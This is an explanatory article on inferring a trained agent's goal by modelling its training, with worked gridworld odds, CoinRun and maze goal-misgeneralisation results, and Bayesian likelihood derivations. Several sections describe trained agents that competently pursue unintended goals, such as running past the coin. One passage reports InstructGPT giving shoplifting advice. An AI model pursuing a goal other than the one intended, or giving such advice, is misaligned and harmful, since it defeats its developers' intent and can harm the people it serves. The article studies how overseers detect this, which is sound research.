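# Inferring an agent's goal by modelling how it was trained

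## Goal inference and the two ways to model observed behaviour

Goal inference means working out what an agent pursues from what it does. Researchers in artificial intelligence usually represent the goal as a reward function, which assigns a number to each thing that can happen, and look for the reward function that best explains the behaviour. They call this inverse reinforcement learning because reinforcement learning starts from a reward and arrives at behaviour by trial and error.

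To infer an agent's goal from its behaviour, an observer needs an observation model, which is an assumed rule for how probable that behaviour would be under each candidate reward. Most work uses a planner model, in which the agent knows its reward and plans for it, either perfectly or with random slips. But many artificial agents never planned for a known reward. Instead, a learning algorithm adjusted them over many episodes, sometimes badly. The alternative is to model this training process, which can lead to a different conclusion about the goal.

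### A grid with two possible goals

An agent starts in the middle of the bottom row of a grid with three rows and three columns. The top-left cell is red, the top-right cell is blue, and an episode ends when the agent enters either one. At each step the agent moves up, down, left or right, and a move into the outer wall leaves it where it was. The agent's cell is the state, $s$, and its move is the action, $a$. A policy gives the probability of each action in each state.

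The observer considers two rewards. The red reward is 1 for entering the red cell and 0 otherwise, and the blue reward is defined the same way for the blue cell. The return of an episode is the sum of its rewards, with each later step discounted by a further factor of $\gamma$. With $\gamma = 0.9$, an agent that receives its reward on the third move has a return of $0.9^2 = 0.81$.

The action value $Q(s,a)$ is the return to expect from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and following some policy afterwards. If that policy is the best one available, the value is the optimal action value, $Q^*(s,a)$. For the opening move the optimal values are:

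| Opening move | $Q^*$ under the red reward | $Q^*$ under the blue reward |
|---|---|---|
| Left | 0.810 | 0.656 |
| Up | 0.810 | 0.810 |
| Right | 0.656 | 0.810 |
| Down (into the wall) | 0.729 | 0.729 |

A move left is on a three-move path to the red cell. An agent heading for the blue cell can also start by moving left, but this detour adds two moves.

### Bayes' rule and the Boltzmann-rational likelihood

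Write $D$ for the observed states and actions and $R$ for a candidate reward. Bayes' rule then gives the probability of each reward after the observation:

$$P(R \mid D) = \frac{P(D \mid R)\,P(R)}{P(D)}$$

The prior, $P(R)$, is what the observer believed about the reward before seeing the data. The likelihood, $P(D \mid R)$, is the observation model evaluated on the data. *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ramachandran and Amir, 2007) applied Bayes' rule to rewards when the field mostly looked for a single answer. Ramachandran and Amir objected that behaviour rarely contains enough information to identify one, and gave a four-state example in which at least three reasonable rewards explain the same policy. The same ambiguity arises in the grid, where an opening move up is equally good for both goals, so the posterior equals the prior. Several rewards can fit equally well even with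 unlimited demonstrations, as Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues point out in *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026).

For the likelihood, Ramachandran and Amir made the probability of an action grow exponentially with its optimal value. With the normalising term written out, as Bajgar and colleagues do, the formula is

$$P(D \mid R) = \prod_{t} \frac{\exp\big(\beta\, Q^*(s_t,a_t)\big)}{\sum_{a'} \exp\big(\beta\, Q^*(s_t,a')\big)}$$

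where $Q^*$ is the optimal action value under $R$ and the sum runs over all actions open to the agent in that state. This is the Boltzmann-rational model, so called because the expression has the form of the Boltzmann distribution in physics, with $\beta$ as the inverse of the temperature. The full probability of the data would also include the chance of each transition between states, but those factors are the same for every candidate reward and cancel in the posterior.

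If the agent first moves left and $\beta = 10$, the model gives that move a probability of 0.376 under the red reward and 0.081 under the blue one, a ratio of 4.66. An observer who began with even odds would then assign red a probability of 82%. With $\beta = 1$, the same move would raise that probability only to 54%, and with $\beta = 50$, to more than 99.9%.

The inference depends heavily on the rationality parameter $\beta$. At zero the agent chooses at random, and at large values it almost always takes a best action. Ramachandran and Amir, who write it as $\alpha$, describe it as the observer's degree of confidence in the agent's ability to choose well, while Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, treat it as a property of the agent, the level of determinism in its actions. Either way, one number has to cover every reason why the agent might fall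 short of the best action. The effect of a given value also depends on the units of reward, since multiplying all rewards by ten has the same effect as multiplying $\beta$ by ten.

Researchers adopted the model because of evidence about people. Baker and colleagues showed volunteers animated figures moving through simple mazes and asked what the figures were heading for. Inverting a noisy planner predicted the answers well. That result concerns how people interpret behaviour, not how agents produce it. *Efficient Probabilistic Performance Bounds for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017) cites several studies of how people act, in which the same likelihood predicted human actions or supported accurate learning from human demonstrations. Researchers now also apply the model to artificial agents. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) fits a one-step version to the actions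 of language models, scoring each action by the value of the state it leads to.

### How a trained agent comes by its behaviour

A training procedure consists of a learning algorithm, its settings, a method for initialising the agent, the training environments and a stopping point. The developer supplies the training reward. A seed, the starting point for the random numbers, fixes the agent's initial weights, its exploratory moves and the order of its data. A training run is one execution of the procedure with a given reward and seed, and it produces the agent's policy.

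In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Young, 2026), an agent learns to reach a coloured shape in randomly generated 8×8 mazes. The reward is +1 for touching the right object and −0.1 for every other step, and each stage of training lasts 3 million steps. The agent never receives a description of the goal to plan for, and the reward affects its policy only through the episodes it happens to experience.

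The difference between the two ways of modelling behaviour matters most when the agent makes mistakes. *Accounting for Human Learning when Inferring Human Preferences* (Giles and Chan, 2020) defines a planner as a map from a reward to a policy, so each reward yields one policy. Training has no such map unless the random seed is part of the input, because the same reward can yield a good policy on one run and a poor one on the next.

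That undercuts the product over steps in the Boltzmann-rational likelihood. Ramachandran and Amir justify the product by assuming that the agent's policy is stationary, meaning it stays the same throughout the observation, and so treat each action as independent evidence about the reward. They give an agent trained by reinforcement learning as an example that fits their assumptions. Stationarity does make the actions independent for an observer who knows the policy. But an observer who knows only the reward is unsure which policy the seed produced, and each action narrows that down and so helps to predict the next one. Stationarity therefore makes each action independent evidence about the reward only if the reward determines the policy.

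The grid shows how large the error can get. Suppose a developer trains an agent on the blue reward using Q-learning, an algorithm that keeps a table of estimated action values and updates it after each move. Early in training, the agent happens to reach the blue cell by a long route that starts with a move left. As it repeats that route, its estimates for those moves rise, while its estimates for untried moves stay at their initial value of zero. If the agent stops exploring before it finds a better route, it will take the long one in every later episode.

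Now let an observer see only the opening moves of ten episodes. All ten are moves left. The Boltzmann-rational likelihood multiplies the odds in favour of red by 4.66 each time, which comes to about 4.8 million to one for the wrong reward. Yet the ten moves are a single fact about a single run. If half of all runs on the red reward ended in a policy that always opens left, and a tenth of runs on the blue reward did, the evidence would favour red by five to one however often the observer watched. (Those two shares are invented. Obtaining real ones, and averaging the likelihood over the policies that training produces, is most of the work in the alternative approach.)

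Lowering $\beta$ does not fix this. Each slip becomes more probable, but the model still counts the tenth identical slip as independent evidence. Laidlaw and Dragan (2022) criticise models of people for the same reason in *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution*. Their example is a commuter who takes a longer route to work four days in a row. Even when given the commuter's reward, a Boltzmann-rational model still predicts the shortest route on the fifth day, because past actions do not affect its predictions. They instead assign probabilities to whole policies, with better policies exponentially more likely, so that an observer can learn a person's habits from a few actions.

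Their distribution ties actions together over time, as a model of a trained agent must. But it ranks policies only by expected return, and a training procedure may produce policies in quite different proportions. *Temporal-Causal Inference for Reinforcement Learning via Automata Learning* (2026) reports the final returns of 50 seeds on a task modelled on genetic therapy. The returns of one Q-learning variant split into a dense cluster of low values and a broad spread of higher ones, which the average return does not show.

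Seeds can matter more than the reward. *Why2Speak* (2026) compared two rewards, with three training runs each, and found that results varied more between runs than between rewards. Under one reward, the measured effect changed sign from seed to seed. Three runs per reward is a small sample, but an observer who had seen only one of these agents would have had little basis for saying which reward produced it.

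The planner model can still be useful for trained agents. Ramachandran and Amir tested their method on a Q-learning agent that they deliberately trained to less than optimal performance, and the method recovered the reward substantially better than an earlier algorithm did. However, the agent was still reasonably close to optimal, and both methods assumed a planner. Brown and Young offer stronger support. For each agent, they fitted a score to every object, assuming that the agent's choices between two objects are Boltzmann-rational. With these scores, they correctly predicted the favoured object in about 90% of the pairs held out from the fitting. A trained agent's choices can therefore be consistent enough for the Boltzmann form to summarise them. The scores describe what the agent pursues after training, which may differ from the training reward (the failure known as goal misgeneralisation).

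### Three uses of reinforcement learning

Papers on goal inference use reinforcement learning for three different jobs, and the shared name makes them easy to confuse.

An observer can use reinforcement learning as a solver, to compute the $Q^*$ that the Boltzmann-rational likelihood requires for every candidate reward. In the standard method, as Mandyam, Li and colleagues (2023) describe it in *Kernel Density Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, the observer draws candidate rewards one at a time and runs reinforcement learning afresh for each. Amado, Mirsky and Meneguzzi (2022), in *Goal Recognition as Reinforcement Learning*, learn one table of action values per possible goal in advance, then pick the goal whose table best matches the observed actions. The behaviour in their tests came from Fast Downward, a conventional planning program, rather than from trained agents. Only the observer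 learned, as a substitute for planning that took less computation. They stopped the learning before the tables converged and found the results good enough to tell goals apart. An observation model should describe failures in the agent's own training, but a solver's failure to converge is an error in the observer's calculation.

Reinforcement learning can be modelled as the origin of the agent, meaning that it took place before the observer arrived and explains why the agent has its policy. Brown and Young's agents are an example. Some trained on one object and then on another, and preferences from the earlier stage persisted after the later one, even for features that played no part in the later goal. When the two goals shared a feature, reversing their order could change the final preferences considerably. A planner model that takes only the latest reward as input cannot represent these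 effects, because it would make the same prediction for two agents with the same latest reward but different histories.

When an agent improves while the observer watches, its policy changes from one episode to the next, and the observer can model its behaviour as **learning still in progress**. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Non-Stationary Learning Agents*, Sivakumar, Shen and colleagues (2024) infer a reward from states and actions recorded during training, and note that existing methods commonly assume a stationary expert. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from a Gradient-based Learner* (2020) gives the observer more information, the learner's policy parameters after each update, and seeks the reward that explains the updates. The direction of change is also evidence about the agent's goal. For example, if an agent tries the red cell once and then stops going there, the observer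 learns something that no single snapshot of its policy would show.

Giles and Chan measured how much the wrong choice of model can impair goal inference. They simulated agents in a 5×5 grid with 25 candidate rewards, so a uniform prior gave the true reward a probability of 4%. Some agents were Boltzmann-rational planners and others were Q-learners that were still learning. When the observer mistook either kind for the other, the probability on the true reward was still barely above 4% after 181 episodes. An observer can therefore watch a great deal of behaviour and learn almost nothing from it, purely because the observation model is wrong. The size of the loss may not carry over to larger worlds, since these were tiny and the agents were fairly noisy.

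An observer can infer a different goal, or hold the same one less confidently, after replacing the planner with a model of the agent's training, whether that training is complete or still under way. In the grid above, the replacement cut the odds from millions to one down to five to one, but the observer still favoured the same reward. Whether it can also change which reward is favoured depends on how often training on each candidate reward goes wrong and what the agent does when it has.

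## Deciding whether to infer the training reward or the goal pursued

A trained agent's "goal" may mean either its training reward or its pursued goal, which is the objective that best predicts what the agent does, including in situations unlike its training. To infer the training reward, an observer needs a training-run likelihood, which averages the probability of the observed behaviour over the policies that training on a candidate reward produces. With a planner model, the observer instead finds the reward that would make the behaviour sensible, which describes the pursued goal, so the two methods can give different answers that are both correct.

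*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) makes the same distinction between a "design objective" and a "revealed objective". It adds an "ideal objective", which is what the designers had in mind and has to be inferred separately. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) treats the reward function that a designer writes as evidence of what the designer wants, and interprets it in light of the training situations the designer was thinking of. An observer could therefore identify the training reward exactly and still not know what the designer wanted.

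### The CoinRun experiments

Goal misgeneralisation occurs when an agent remains competent in a new situation but pursues a different goal from the one its training rewarded. The standard example uses CoinRun, a platform game that *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced to test how agents cope with unfamiliar levels. The character starts at the far left of each level and must get past obstacles to reach a coin at the far right. The only reward is for collecting the coin. The level ends when the character collects the coin or dies, or after 1,000 steps.

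Koch, Langosco and colleagues (2021), in *Objective Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent on 100,000 such levels for 200 million steps. (A later version is titled *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*.) They then tested the agent with the coin in random but reachable places. It still dodged the obstacles but generally ignored the coin and ran to the right-hand end of the level, picking up the coin only when it happened to run into it.

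A count of coins collected can hide this, because an agent that simply moves right can look like one that seeks the coin but often fails. In *CoinRun* (2023), Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues repeated the experiment, and their agent got the coin in 59.13% of 50,000 test levels. A simple script that only moved or jumped to the right got it in 55.50%. Shah and colleagues' own CoinRun agent earned nearly the same reward when they made the coin invisible, so it was evidently not steering towards the coin.

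The failure depends on the training levels. Koch and colleagues trained further agents with the coin placed randomly in 0, 2, 3, 6 or 11% of levels, then tested them all with the coin always placed randomly. They counted failures where the agent died or got stuck separately from those where it missed the coin and reached the end of the level. The second kind became less frequent as the share of training levels with a randomly placed coin increased. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, read these results as showing that 2% was enough to prevent goal misgeneralisation in CoinRun.

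Their own experiments show that such a small share is not always enough. In one, a mouse earns a reward for reaching cheese that is usually in the top-left corner of a maze. With standard training, the mouse went to the corner instead of the cheese unless at least about 10% of the training mazes had the cheese elsewhere. A task with keys and chests had a similar threshold, while in a third task about 1% was enough.

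Rare exceptions may have no effect. Suppose returns lie between 0 and 1, and the cheese is away from the corner in a fraction $\alpha$ of training mazes. A policy that always goes to the corner does as well as possible in the other mazes and loses at most 1 in each exception, so its average return is at most $\alpha$ below the best possible. If training can stop anywhere within $\varepsilon$ of the best return, and $\alpha \le \varepsilon$, it can stop at this policy. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove a general version of this result, which shows that training can produce the wrong goal but not how likely it is to do so.

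They also tested methods that choose training levels by regret, meaning the gap between the agent's return on a level and the best return available there. A mouse that ignores the cheese has high regret when the cheese is away from the corner, so these methods select such mazes more often. When only 1% of the underlying mazes had the cheese away from the corner, all of these methods produced agents that went to the cheese. In the task with keys and chests, however, one of them did worse than standard training because it estimated the best available return badly.

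### What an observer can conclude from a run past the coin

Suppose an observer watches a CoinRun agent run past a coin and considers two candidate rewards, one for collecting the coin and one for reaching the end of the level.

Under a planner model, each step away from a reachable coin is a mistake if the agent's goal is the coin, and a good move if its goal is the end of the level. The observer therefore soon favours the end of the level. That describes well what the agent pursues, but it is the wrong answer about the training reward, because the developer rewarded the coin.

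If the observer uses a training-run likelihood and knows that the coin was always at the end of the level during training, watching the agent can't change their belief about the training reward. As Armstrong and colleagues point out, the two rewards coincide in those levels, because reaching the end and getting the coin are the same event. Two runs with the same seed, one on each reward, would therefore go through the same experiences and updates, and finish with the same policy. Any later behaviour, in any level, is then equally probable under both rewards. An observer who initially thought the coin was the likelier reward can still think so, while also believing that the agent pursues the end of the level.

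The training-run likelihood can still rule out other candidates. For instance, training on a reward for staying near the start would rarely produce an agent that runs right. The likelihood can also distinguish a coin reward from an end-of-level reward if some training levels had the coin somewhere other than the end. Suppose that, with enough of these levels, 5% of runs on the coin reward and 95% of runs on the end-of-level reward produced an agent that ran past coins. Seeing such an agent would favour the end-of-level reward by 19 to one.

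The training method matters as much as the levels. Suppose a mouse ignores the cheese after training in which 1% of the mazes had the cheese somewhere other than the corner. If its developer used standard training, this behaviour is little evidence of whether the reward was for the cheese or the corner, since Abdel Sadek and colleagues found that standard training on the cheese reward also produces it. If the developer used one of the regret-based methods, the same behaviour would be strong evidence that the reward was not for the cheese.

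### Predicting behaviour without naming a single goal

Often the observer mainly wants to know what the agent will do somewhere new. One approach is to name the pursued goal and assume the agent will plan for it, but a goal that fits all the behaviour so far may stop fitting when the environment next changes. In the later version of the CoinRun paper, the agent seemed to want to reach the end wall, so Koch and colleagues made the wall permeable. The agent reached the wall in 114 cases, and each time it ran through and kept going right, so "move right" was a better description than "reach the wall".

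Part of the same agent's network predicted future reward. This prediction, called the value estimate, guides learning but does not choose actions. It was highest when the agent was just in front of the wall. The agent's actions and its value estimate therefore suggested different goals, neither of which was the coin.

*Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (2023) defines a training-compatible goal set as the set of rewards that fit what the trained agent does in the states it visited during training. For CoinRun, this set includes rewards for getting the coin and rewards for reaching the end of the level. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) shows that even if an observer assumes the agent is competent and optimal, the agent's behaviour only narrows its actions in a new environment to a range, because the observer does not know the agent's model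 of the world.

A model of training offers a way to predict behaviour without choosing one goal from the set. The observer takes rewards in proportion to their posterior probability and simulates several training runs on each. For each reward, the observer then weights the resulting policies by how well they fit the observed behaviour, and runs them in the new setting. Write $\pi_{R,k}$ for the policy from the $k$-th simulated run on reward $R$, and $y$ for a possible behaviour in the new setting. The prediction is

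$$P(y \mid D) \approx \sum_R P(R \mid D)\,\frac{\sum_k P(D \mid \pi_{R,k})\,P(y \mid \pi_{R,k})}{\sum_k P(D \mid \pi_{R,k})}$$

The fraction is a weighted average over the policies trained on one reward. Its denominator makes the weights for each reward add up to one. Without it, how well a reward's policies fit the data would be counted twice, because the posterior $P(R \mid D)$ already includes that fit.

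For example, an observer has seen a CoinRun agent only in ordinary levels and wants to know what it will do when the coin moves. The observer simulates ten training runs on the coin reward. All ten policies fit the data equally well, but when the coin moves, eight run past it and two fetch it (again, invented numbers). The observer therefore predicts an 80% chance that the agent will run past the coin. If the agent does so once, the two coin-fetching policies lose most of their weight, and the prediction for the next level rises towards 100%. Adding the end-of-level reward as a candidate would not change these predictions, because training on it gives the same policies. The observer can thus predict the agent's behaviour confidently without knowing which reward produced it.

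The simulated policies can also reveal behaviour that the observer had not thought to describe as a goal, such as running through a permeable wall. This works only if the simulated training is similar enough to the real training to reproduce the behaviour. The method also requires a lot of computation. Each CoinRun training run took about 30 hours on a graphics processor, so a hundred would take about 3,000 hours.

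Other methods may need less compute than simulating the agent's full training. Brown and Young's method predicts an agent's preferences from its sequence of training goals by simulating how ten numbers change during training, rather than a network with 4.8 million parameters. They fitted one set of 57 settings to all 298 of their agents. In a separate test, they fitted the settings only to agents trained on a single goal, and the method successfully predicted the preferences of agents trained on two goals in turn. A version that considered only the last goal did worse. But they trained each agent with one seed, so the method predicts a typical agent for each training history, and the observer would still need to know how much agents with the same history vary. Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues (2025), in *Supervised Reward Inference*, train a model on examples of behaviour paired with known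 rewards, and extend it to predict actions directly. Simulated training runs could supply such examples.

Shah and colleagues suggest a related safeguard, keeping many models that all perform well in training and asking a person to decide when the models disagree. They warn that requiring unanimous agreement may make the system too cautious, while averaging the models makes its decisions depend heavily on the prior. With little data, the prediction above also depends heavily on the prior, meaning which rewards the observer considered and how probable each seemed at the start.

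### When the developer already knows the training reward

A developer who wrote the reward function can look it up, so inferring it from behaviour seems pointless. This is true for agents like those in CoinRun. Their developers knew that the reward was for the coin, but needed to find out what the agent would do when the coin moved. A model of training can help only with that prediction. Because the reward is known, the sum over rewards in the formula above reduces to a single term.

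Outsiders, such as a company that buys an agent or a regulator that examines one, may have no access to the code or records that specify the reward. They may know or guess roughly how the developer trained the agent but still need to infer the reward it was trained on.

Even developers can be unsure what they rewarded, because many of them train agents on a reward function learned from data. *Understanding Learned Reward Functions* (2020) examines a learned reward for a small grid in which the true reward is 1 when the agent covers a goal block. When the researchers removed the block, the learned function also gave 1, so an agent trained on it would have an incentive to destroy the goal block. The developer can compute the function's exact value for any event, yet may not know what it rewards until someone tests it or sees what training on it produces.

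The reward signal may also differ from what the developer intended. Shah and colleagues discuss InstructGPT, a language model that OpenAI fine-tuned on human preferences to be helpful, truthful and harmless. Asked how to steal from a grocery store, it gave detailed advice. Training may have included so few harmful questions that the model learned to be informative whatever the question, which would be goal misgeneralisation. But the people who rated its answers during training had instructions to put helpfulness first, so they might have preferred the harmful answer, in which case the model did what its training rewarded. One of InstructGPT's developers guessed that the raters had disagreed with one another. Shah and colleagues could not settle which explanation was right. If it was the first, the remedy is more varied training questions, and if it was the second, the remedy is different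 instructions to raters.

### What the observer can watch

How much an observer can learn about either the training reward or the pursued goal also depends on the kind of behaviour available:

| Available behaviour | Training reward | Pursued goal |
|---|---|---|
| One frozen policy (an agent that no longer learns) | Weak evidence, from a single run | Strong evidence, if the observer can test the agent where candidate goals call for different actions |
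| Several independent runs on the same reward | Stronger evidence with each run | Evidence about each agent, and about how much their goals vary |
| A training record | Evidence from how behaviour changed with experience | Evidence about each stage, which may not hold for the finished agent |

In the grid with the red and blue cells, observing one agent that always opened left gave odds of five to one in favour of the red reward. If a second agent, trained independently on the same reward, did the same, the odds would rise to 25 to one. Observing several agents helps less with inferring one particular agent's goal, because agents trained on the same reward can learn different goals.

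An agent's training history can correct a wrong inference drawn from its behaviour at one point in training. Shah and colleagues trained an agent that earns reward by chopping down trees and keeps learning throughout. The trees grow back faster when more of them are standing. As the agent got better at chopping, it cleared nearly all the trees in most copies of its environment and then earned almost nothing for a long period. Eventually it learned to leave trees alone when few remained. An observer who saw only the skilled early policy might infer that the agent was rewarded for clearing the ground. The later change in behaviour is evidence against that, because training on such a reward would not tend to produce it.

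None of these kinds of evidence can distinguish between two rewards that coincide throughout training. If the coin was always at the end of the level, even a hundred agents and complete records of their training would not change the relative probability of the coin and end-of-level rewards. The observer has to get other information, for example by reading the developer's code or asking the developer. Armstrong and colleagues used such information to correct the agent. Their algorithm produced both rewards as hypotheses, and a person could choose between them by looking at two images. After further training on the coin hypothesis, the agent collected the coin in 71.70% of levels.

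## Writing the likelihood over training runs

The training-run likelihood averages over seeds because an observer rarely knows which seed the developer used. In a simple example, averaging at the wrong point in the calculation turns odds of three to one into odds of billions to one.

### Deriving the average

The seed is $\omega$, and training on reward $R$ with that seed produces the policy $\pi_{R,\omega}$. The data $D$ come from one agent that no longer learns.

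Suppose for a moment that the observer knows the seed. The policy then follows from the reward, and each action depends only on the current state, so the probabilities multiply:

$$P(D \mid R, \omega) = P(s_1)\prod_{t} \pi_{R,\omega}(a_t \mid s_t)\; P(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t)$$

An observer who does not know the seed has to average this expression over all the seeds the developer might have used. The factors for the starting state and the transitions do not depend on the seed, so they move outside the average and cancel, as they did for the Boltzmann-rational likelihood. What remains is the training-run likelihood:

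$$P(D \mid R) \propto \mathbb{E}_{\omega}\Big[\prod_{t} \pi_{R,\omega}(a_t \mid s_t)\Big]$$

The product covers every step of every episode in which the observer watched this agent. The whole product is inside the average because one seed produced the agent's entire policy. The Boltzmann-rational likelihood has a product but no average, so it treats each error as independent.

If the observer watches several agents, each trained on the same reward with its own seed, there is one average per agent, and the averages multiply:

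$$P(D_1, \dots, D_m \mid R) \propto \prod_{j=1}^{m} \mathbb{E}_{\omega}\Big[\prod_{t} \pi_{R,\omega}(a_{j,t} \mid s_{j,t})\Big]$$

It often helps to group the seeds by the policy they lead to. Let $P(\pi \mid R)$ be the share of runs on reward $R$ that end in policy $\pi$. Then

$$P(D \mid R) = \sum_{\pi} P(\pi \mid R)\, P(D \mid \pi)$$

The Boltzmann-rational model also fits this form, with $P(\pi \mid R)$ equal to 1 for a single noisy policy and 0 for all others. Modelling training means replacing that policy with the distribution of policies that the training procedure produces.

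The derivation assumes that the developer chose the seed without regard to the reward, that the observer knows the training procedure, and that the agent has no memory. If the agent remembers earlier steps, each factor becomes the probability of the action given everything the agent has seen so far, and the rest of the derivation doesn't change.

### An agent that always goes to the nearer goal

All the numbers in this example are invented. An agent can end each episode at a near goal, N, or a far goal, F. The observer considers two training rewards:

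| Training reward | Pays at N | Pays at F | Runs that settle on N | Runs that settle on F |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $R_N$ | 1 | 0 | 98% | 2% |
| $R_F$ | 0.3 | 1 | 30% | 70% |

Under $R_F$ the far goal is clearly better, but an agent exploring at random will usually reach the near one first. It earns 0.3 there, learns to go back, and in 30% of runs stops exploring before it has learned to reach F. Such a run is an optimisation failure, meaning that its final policy earns much less than the best return available under its training reward. Every final policy goes to the goal it has settled on in 95% of episodes and to the other goal in the remaining 5%.

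The observer watches one agent for 20 episodes, and it goes to N every time. A policy that has settled on N does this with probability $0.95^{20} = 0.358$. A policy that has settled on F would have to slip 20 times in a row, which has a probability of about $10^{-26}$. The two likelihoods are therefore

$$P(D \mid R_N) \approx 0.98 \times 0.358 = 0.351$$

$$P(D \mid R_F) \approx 0.30 \times 0.358 = 0.108$$

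The odds in favour of $R_N$ are 3.3 to one, so an observer who began with even odds should now assign it a probability of 0.77. The factor of 0.358 appears in both lines and cancels, leaving the ratio of the two shares, 0.98 to 0.30. Watching the same agent for longer cannot raise the odds above that ratio. One trip to F among the 20 would also have made little difference, because a policy settled on N makes such slips equally often under either reward.

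Pooling episodes across training runs gives a badly wrong likelihood for repeated observations of one agent. Suppose the observer simulates many runs on each reward, pools their episodes, and finds that 93.2% of episodes under $R_N$ end at N, against 32% under $R_F$. Both figures are correct for a single episode, but raising them to the twentieth power gives odds of about 2 billion to one for $R_N$. Those odds would be right if the observer had watched 20 separately trained agents for one episode each. If the observer has instead watched one agent 20 times, the calculation understates the probability of the data under $R_F$ by a factor of about 850 million.

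The table shows how the odds for $R_N$ grow with the number of episodes when every episode ends at N. It compares an observer who averages over runs correctly with one who averages each episode separately and one who uses a Boltzmann-rational choice between the two goals with $\beta = 2$.

| Episodes | Training-run likelihood | Averaging each episode separately | Boltzmann-rational, $\beta = 2$ |
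|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.91 | 2.91 | 4.45 |
| 2 | 3.25 | 8.48 | 19.8 |
| 5 | 3.27 | 210 | 1,750 |
| 20 | 3.27 | 1.9 billion | 9.4 trillion |

The first column levels off because each episode changes what the observer should expect of the next. An observer who assumes $R_F$ initially gives a 30% chance that the agent is one of those stuck on N. That chance rises to 89% after one trip to N and to over 99% after two. From then on, the observer expects further trips to N about 95% of the time under $R_F$, exactly as under $R_N$, so they no longer help distinguish the two rewards.

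Each independent training run adds evidence. If four agents are trained separately on the same unknown reward and each goes to N in 20 of 20 episodes, the odds for $R_N$ rise to $3.27^4$, or 114 to one. Eighty such episodes from a single agent would leave the odds at 3.3 to one.

An agent that settles on F is much stronger evidence about which reward was used than one that settles on N. Training on $R_F$ produces an agent that settles on F in 70% of runs and training on $R_N$ in only 2%, so one such agent gives odds of 35 to one for $R_F$. Three agents that settle on N would cancel that evidence almost exactly. N is weaker evidence because training on $R_F$ often fails by producing an agent that settles on N, as successful training on $R_N$ does, while training on $R_N$ rarely produces one that settles on F. The odds are also sensitive to small changes in that 2% share. If it were 1%, a single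 agent that settled on F would give odds of about 70 to one.

The likelihood of a behaviour is its share among the agents the observer could have met, which may differ from its share among all runs. Suppose the developer measures each agent's return and discards nine out of ten of those that settled on the wrong goal. Such agents then make up only about 4% of those released under $R_F$, and observing an agent that always goes to N favours $R_N$ over $R_F$ by about 24 to one. An observer who ignores the discarding will assign too much probability to rewards on which training often fails.

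### Why fitting the rationality parameter does not help

The Boltzmann-rational column in the table treats the choice of goal as a single action whose value is the reward at that goal. With $\beta = 2$, an agent trained on $R_N$ goes to N with probability 0.88, and one trained on $R_F$ does so with probability 0.20. The ratio is 4.45, and raising it to the twentieth power gives odds of roughly $10^{13}$ to one in favour of $R_N$. These odds are far too high for a conclusion about the training reward, even though the agent does pursue N.

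The obvious response is to choose a better $\beta$. Under $R_F$, the probability of going to N is

$$P(\text{N} \mid R_F, \beta) = \frac{e^{0.3\beta}}{e^{0.3\beta} + e^{\beta}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{0.7\beta}}$$

This is at most 1/2, a value it reaches only at $\beta = 0$. Twenty trips to N therefore have a probability of at most $2^{-20}$ under $R_F$, whatever $\beta$ the observer chooses. Under $R_N$ the probability approaches 1 as $\beta$ grows. If the observer fits $\beta$ separately for each reward, which makes the likelihood under $R_F$ as high as possible, the odds for $R_N$ are $2^{20}$, or about a million to one. If the observer averages over $\beta$ instead, the probability under $R_F$ is still at most $2^{-20}$, because that bound holds for every $\beta$.

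An observer can get any odds by choosing a very small $\beta$ for both rewards, but the resulting model describes the agent's behaviour very poorly. With $\beta = 0.07$, the 20 episodes favour $R_N$ by the correct 3.3 to one, but the model implies that an agent trained on $R_N$ goes to N only 52% of the time, when this agent went there all 20 times. The odds are also correct only at 20 episodes. After 100 trips to N, the model would give about 370 to one, when the correct odds would still be 3.3 to one.

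More flexible versions of $\beta$ have the same limit. *Boltzmann State-Dependent Rationality* (Lerner, 2024) replaces the constant with a function $\beta(s)$, so that a person can be more reliable in some states than in others. This is useful where some decisions are harder, but at the fork between N and F any positive value still makes F more probable under $R_F$. A negative value would reverse the preference and allow the agent to choose N consistently. Both rewards would then explain the data almost perfectly, so the answer would depend on how often the observer expected $\beta$ to be negative. An observer could assume that it is negative in 30% of agents trained on $R_F$, draw its sign once per agent, and average over agents. That would give roughly the right odds, but it amounts to using the training-run likelihood, and the observer would still need knowledge of the training to arrive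 at the 30%.

In *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2024) consider an observer who sees an agent's full policy but may be wrong about the rule that turns the agent's reward into that policy. They ask when the inferred reward will still rank all possible policies in the same order as the true reward. For an observer who assumes the Boltzmann-rational model, they prove that this happens exactly when the agent is also Boltzmann-rational, with the same discount factor and environment that the observer assumes. The observer can be wrong only about $\beta$, whose true value may even vary from one reward to another.

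Their theorem concerns rules that give one policy per reward, and a training procedure becomes such a rule once the seed is fixed. If training on $R_F$ gets stuck at N for some seed, the resulting policy goes to the worse goal 95% of the time. No positive $\beta$ allows this, so the theorem gives no guarantee for that seed. Unlimited data would not help, since the theorem already assumes that the observer knows the policy exactly.

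Smaller errors can also distort the inferred reward. Skalse and Abate also consider agents whose policies always stay close to what the observer's model predicts, and show that neither the Boltzmann-rational model nor the perfectly rational one is robust to all such small departures. In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, Skalse and Abate (2024) conclude that a very mild error in the model can lead to a very large error in the inferred reward. These are worst-case results, so they show that some small departures cause large errors, but not how often training produces such departures.

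### When the rationality parameter is enough

The Boltzmann-rational model works well when an agent's errors are small, independent of each other, and more frequent where the options are close in value. One example is an agent that has learned accurate action values and chooses actions at random, favouring those with higher values.

There is decent evidence that people choose more consistently when one option is clearly better. *Noise in Cognition* (Sanborn, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) reviews experiments in which people chose between the same two gambles more than once. When the gambles had similar expected values, people reversed their choice about 25% of the time. When one gamble was at least as good as the other in every respect and better in some, inconsistent choices fell to about 2% to 5%.

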